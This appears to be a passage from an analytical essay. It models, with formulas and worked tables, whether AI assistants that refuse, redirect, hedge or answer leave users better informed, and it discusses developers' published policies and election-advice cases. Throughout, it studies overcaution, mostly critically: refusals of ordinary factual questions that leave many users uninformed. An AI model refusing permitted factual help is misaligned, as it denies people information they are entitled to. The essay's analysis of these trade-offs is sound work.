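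Most of the research on bans finds that large parts of the audience don't follow a banned source, which counts as a success for bans. Applied to refusals, the same finding suggests a failure, because many people would be left with whatever they believed before.

Canada is the closest match on this point, because Meta removed sources that were mostly better than what stayed on Facebook. China's blocks are similar, and the experiment with students in Beijing is one of the few studies in which researchers tested what people knew. In most of the others, researchers counted posts, visits or searches. Those counts can suggest how many people look for a replacement, but not whether those people end up believing something true.

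### One missing answer, and nobody to lead the way

A ban removes speakers or a whole community, but after a refusal the user still has the assistant, which may answer the next question or the same one in different words. Users who are refused therefore have much less reason to leave than Parler's users had.

However, looking elsewhere is also much easier after a refusal than after a ban. Joining a new forum means finding it, registering and getting to know people, while pasting a question into a search engine takes a few seconds. The share of users who move after a ban could therefore be higher or lower than the share who look elsewhere after a refusal, and the ban studies can't show which.

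Banned communities also had a shared identity and people to organise the move, such as the moderators of r/The_Donald. Having a common cause seems to have helped too, since Reddit's QAnon followers were far more likely to move to Voat than members of r/fatpeoplehate were.

People who get refusals mostly don't know about one another. They have no leader to tell them where to go, so they will probably scatter among search engines, other chatbots, friends and whatever they already read. The Bluesky users who shared screenshots of Google's AI Mode found one another, but they already knew the answer it had withheld.

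Committed opponents of vaccines are more like a banned community, since many already belong to groups that would welcome their questions. In Timoneda's audit, Gemma refused these users far more often than any others, so an average across all users could badly understate the risk for the people a model refuses.

### When declining leaves people better informed

Suppose many people ask an assistant the same factual question. If it answers, a share *a* of them end up holding the right answer. If it declines, a share *s* stop there, a share *r* reach a reliable source and a share *u* reach an unreliable one. The three shares add up to 1. Call the chances that people in these groups end up with the right answer *p*, *h* and *l*. Declining leaves people better informed if:

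s×p + r×h + u×l > a

Nobody has measured how many users stop looking after a refusal or where the rest go, so the numbers below are only illustrative. In this example, 40% of users stop, 50% reach a reliable source and 10% reach an unreliable one. The last column compares each group's gain with what it would have gained from an assistant whose answers leave 86% of people right.

| After a refusal | Share | Chance of being right | Share × chance | Difference from answering |
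|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.200 | −0.144 |
| Reaches a reliable source | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.475 | +0.045 |
| Reaches an unreliable source | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.040 | −0.046 |
| Total | 1.00 | – | 0.715 | −0.145 |

Declining leaves 71.5% of people with the right answer, so it is worse than answering when *a* is 0.86. Almost all of the net loss comes from people who stop looking. The benefit to people who find a source better than the assistant cancels out the harm to those who reach an unreliable one.

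With a weaker assistant, the result reverses. If *a* is 0.65, declining raises the share of people who are right by 6.5 percentage points.

Both values of *a* are plausible. GPT-5.5 answered 89% of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's English voting questions accurately and completely, and Gemini answered 84%. In NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, chatbots debunked 65% of the false claims. None of these figures measures *a* directly, because people may disbelieve a correct answer or notice that an answer is false.

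The left side of the formula is an average of *p*, *h* and *l*, so it can't exceed the highest of them. Declining therefore always hurts users who won't find anything better than the assistant. In the experiment by Churina and colleagues, for example, more people were right after an AI verdict than after their own searches, so no mixture of searching and giving up could have matched the verdict.

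Where a better source exists, whether declining works as well as answering depends largely on how many users reach that source. With the chances in the table, and assuming nobody ends up at an unreliable source, declining would match an assistant with an *a* of 0.86 only if at least 80% of users reached a reliable one. For an *a* of 0.65, a third would be enough.

If refusals send people to unreliable sources, the harm depends heavily on how unreliable those sources are. In the example, if 10 more users out of every 100 went to an unreliable source instead of stopping, there would be only one fewer right answer, because those users had just a 50% chance of being right if they stopped. If only 10% of the source's readers ended up right, there would be four fewer. A person who pastes the exact wording of a new rumour into a search engine may be closer to the second case.

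### How much a redirect helps

A redirect could reduce the number of people who stop. Suppose 20% stop, 75% reach a reliable source and 5% reach an unreliable one:

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.8325

That is nearly 12 points better than a plain refusal. It is slightly worse than an answer from the stronger assistant but much better than one from the weaker assistant.

The assumption that three-quarters of users follow the advice is weak. Only about one in six people clicked through when Facebook pointed them to health authorities. If 17% of users followed the assistant's link, 5% went to an unreliable source and the rest stopped, 57% would end up with the right answer, which is worse than relying on either assistant. People who have just asked a question probably click more often than people scrolling through Facebook, but nobody outside the companies knows how much more.

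Where a refusal sends the user also matters. A link to the page with the answer, such as an election office's list of deadlines, could produce a high *h*. A suggestion to search the web gives the user another task and doesn't direct them to any particular source.

### Confident errors and lost trust

The formula counts someone who is unsure the same as someone who is certain of a falsehood, although the latter may do more damage. For 1,000 users in the first example, we assume that those who stop without the right answer are only unsure, and that everyone else without it believes something false.

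| | Right | Unsure | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stronger assistant answers | 860 | 0 | 140 |
| It declines | 715 | 200 | 85 |

Declining now results in 145 fewer right answers and 55 fewer false beliefs. If being unsure counts as neutral, declining is the better choice when a false belief does more than about 2.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good (145 ÷ 55). That could easily be true of a voting deadline, because someone who is unsure of the date may check it in time, but someone who is confident of the wrong date won't.

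However, the assumption about people who stop favours refusals. Many people ask about a rumour because they already half believe it. If 100 of the 200 unsure users believed something false, declining would leave 185 people wrong, and answering would be better on both counts.

OpenAI addresses the same problem in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. The February 2025 version ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer (OpenAI, 2025). This order seems sensible, but it doesn't settle how sure a model should be before it answers. That depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than none, and on what the user would do after getting none.

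Lost trust is harder to include. A refusal that seems partisan could make someone doubt the assistant's later answers. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that telling people ChatGPT was biased had this effect. Even a small effect could add up. If a user asks ten more questions, a drop of 1.5 percentage points in the chance of being right on each would do as much harm as the first refusal. But in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, a few refusals did not lower people's opinion of a chatbot. Errors can also damage trust, at least when users notice them.

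### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do

The leading developers no longer treat silence as the cautious choice on contested topics. In the February 2025 Model Spec, under the heading "No topic is off limits", OpenAI calls refusing to discuss a polarising subject "itself a form of agenda", arguing that it implicitly endorses the status quo. OpenAI's announcement of that version, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, presents the approach as a commitment to intellectual freedom.

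The Spec's example is a question about Tiananmen Square, where the Chinese army killed pro-democracy protesters in 1989. OpenAI gives two examples of unacceptable replies. One openly refuses, and the other describes the square's cultural importance but leaves out the massacre. Pan and Xu found this kind of silent omission in Chinese models.

OpenAI's reasoning fits that example better than it fits some other refusals. Declining to discuss Tiananmen helps the government that wants people to forget it. But when Gemini declined to answer any election questions in 2024, it withheld information about Trump's victories as well as Biden's, so the rule could leave people uninformed without clearly favouring either side.

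OpenAI also separates questions of fact from questions of value. The model should answer "Is the Earth flat?" from the evidence. For "Should euthanasia be legal?", it should generally explain the laws and the main views without taking a stance. When it presents several views, it should give each one space in proportion to its acceptance and supporting evidence. Following this rule would avoid the false balance that Koehler tested.

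The rule against avoiding topics is a guideline, the type of instruction developers can most easily override, so a company that builds a customer service bot on OpenAI's model can have it decline political questions.

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026, the day after Google fixed AI Mode's refusal to name the winner of the 2020 election. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. One of the new version's five core values is human agency, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach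 questions objectively.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because this risks paternalism. The warning concerns how models interpret requests in general, but it also applies to an assistant that withholds a fact because it judges that the user would be better off without it.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of the character and behaviour it wants from Claude, takes a similar position on facts. It says Claude should never see an unhelpful reply as "an automatically safe choice" and should be accurate and comprehensive on politically sensitive topics. It calls deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy or placate people "epistemic cowardice" and counts them as a breach of honesty.

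Anthropic wants Claude to be more reserved about opinions. By default, Claude should discuss the arguments about a subject such as abortion without giving its own view, as most professionals do with the public. This helps explain why Claude declined the abortion question much more often than GPT-5.5 in Timoneda's audit. A user who received a balanced summary, which the audit counted as a refusal, may have learned as much as one who received an opinion.

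Anthropic instructs Claude to be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even when a business has restricted what Claude may discuss, so that they can look elsewhere. This makes an open refusal better than a silent one, but it helps only people who then find a good source.

Anthropic also suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the best reply for all of them. The company mainly uses this exercise to weigh the risk of misuse, but the calculation above likewise treats a reply as a policy for everyone who asks, including the people who will give up.

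These documents describe intentions. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec, as Constantin reports, and the web page for Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* includes a similar warning about Claude.

### Advice on whom to vote for

Some regulators want chatbots to decline more often, at least when people ask for voting advice. In October 2025, shortly before a parliamentary election, the Dutch data protection authority warned voters not to ask chatbots which party to choose. It had given four chatbots the views of imaginary voters who matched a wide range of parties. More than half the time, the chatbots named one of the same two parties as the best match.

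This is a good reason for an assistant to decline to recommend a party. A voter can't easily tell that the recommendation is skewed, and a popular chatbot could push many people in the same direction. But the warning doesn't justify withholding the date of the election or the parties' positions on housing, which voters need in order to choose for themselves.

Declining to recommend a party also withholds very little from most users. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed a week's sample of 250,000 conversations. People asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude, or roughly one in 50 of those about elections. They more often asked for information that could help them decide, such as where candidates stood on an issue.

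A rule against recommendations is also hard to enforce. After the Los Angeles voter reworded her request, Claude advised her to choose Karen Bass, despite Anthropic's policy of reticence. She had told Claude that she wanted to vote strategically as a progressive, so Claude was partly applying her own preferences. A developer has to decide whether such advice still counts as Claude giving its opinion.

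### Arguments for each kind of reply

The case for declining is strongest when a claim is new and no reliable source has examined it. The assistant has little evidence, its mistakes would reach many people, and a fluent answer can make a guess sound like knowledge. NewsGuard's audits give this argument some support. But the assistant can instead say that it has found no confirmation, which avoids guessing and tells the user more than "I can't discuss that topic" does.

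There is also a case for declining even when the assistant knows the answer. People who have to check things for themselves may get better at it, and society may be more resilient if it doesn't get all its facts from a few companies. The follow-up test by Churina and colleagues gives weak evidence that practice helps. But someone who gives up after a refusal learns nothing from it. To build this skill, an assistant could answer the question and then explain how to check the answer.

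Redirecting users makes most sense when one source is clearly better than the assistant and easy to reach. For example, an assistant that sends people to the official website for election rules avoids spreading an outdated deadline. A redirect helps only those who follow it, and an assistant can provide the same link underneath an answer. But the link alone is still preferable when the assistant is likely to be wrong, because many users would read the answer and ignore the link.

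People who favour hedging argue that an honest source should admit doubt. Anthropic asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence, even when that means contradicting official scientific or government bodies. An assistant that did this would have avoided Facebook's mistake on the origin of Covid-19.

But a hedge is useful only if it appears on a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. Take the stronger assistant, with 86 right answers and 14 wrong ones out of 100, and suppose users disregard half of all hedged answers. If the assistant hedges everything, as it does when it adds "it's a complicated debate" to every political answer, users are left with 43 right beliefs and 7 wrong ones. They have lost 43 right beliefs to avoid 7 wrong ones. If it hedges only 10 of the wrong answers and 10 of the right ones, users keep 81 right beliefs and 9 wrong ones, which is much better because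 they lose only 5 right beliefs to avoid 5 wrong ones.

Of the four options, only answering with sources helps people who would otherwise stop looking, and those people account for most of the loss in the calculation. It also gives the others sources to check. In NPR's test of foreign propaganda, chatbots with web access had complete failures less often than search engines, so sending users to search engines would not have protected them.

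The main objection is that citations can make an answer look better supported than it is. Some replies in Forum AI's audit cited state-controlled outlets, and some claims in Google's AI summaries were not supported by the pages they cited. Many users never open the links, so they won't discover this. Developers should therefore still measure how often answers are right, even when the answers cite sources. Where accuracy is low, such as on local voting rules that have just changed, a direct link to the official page may still leave more people correctly informed than an answer would.
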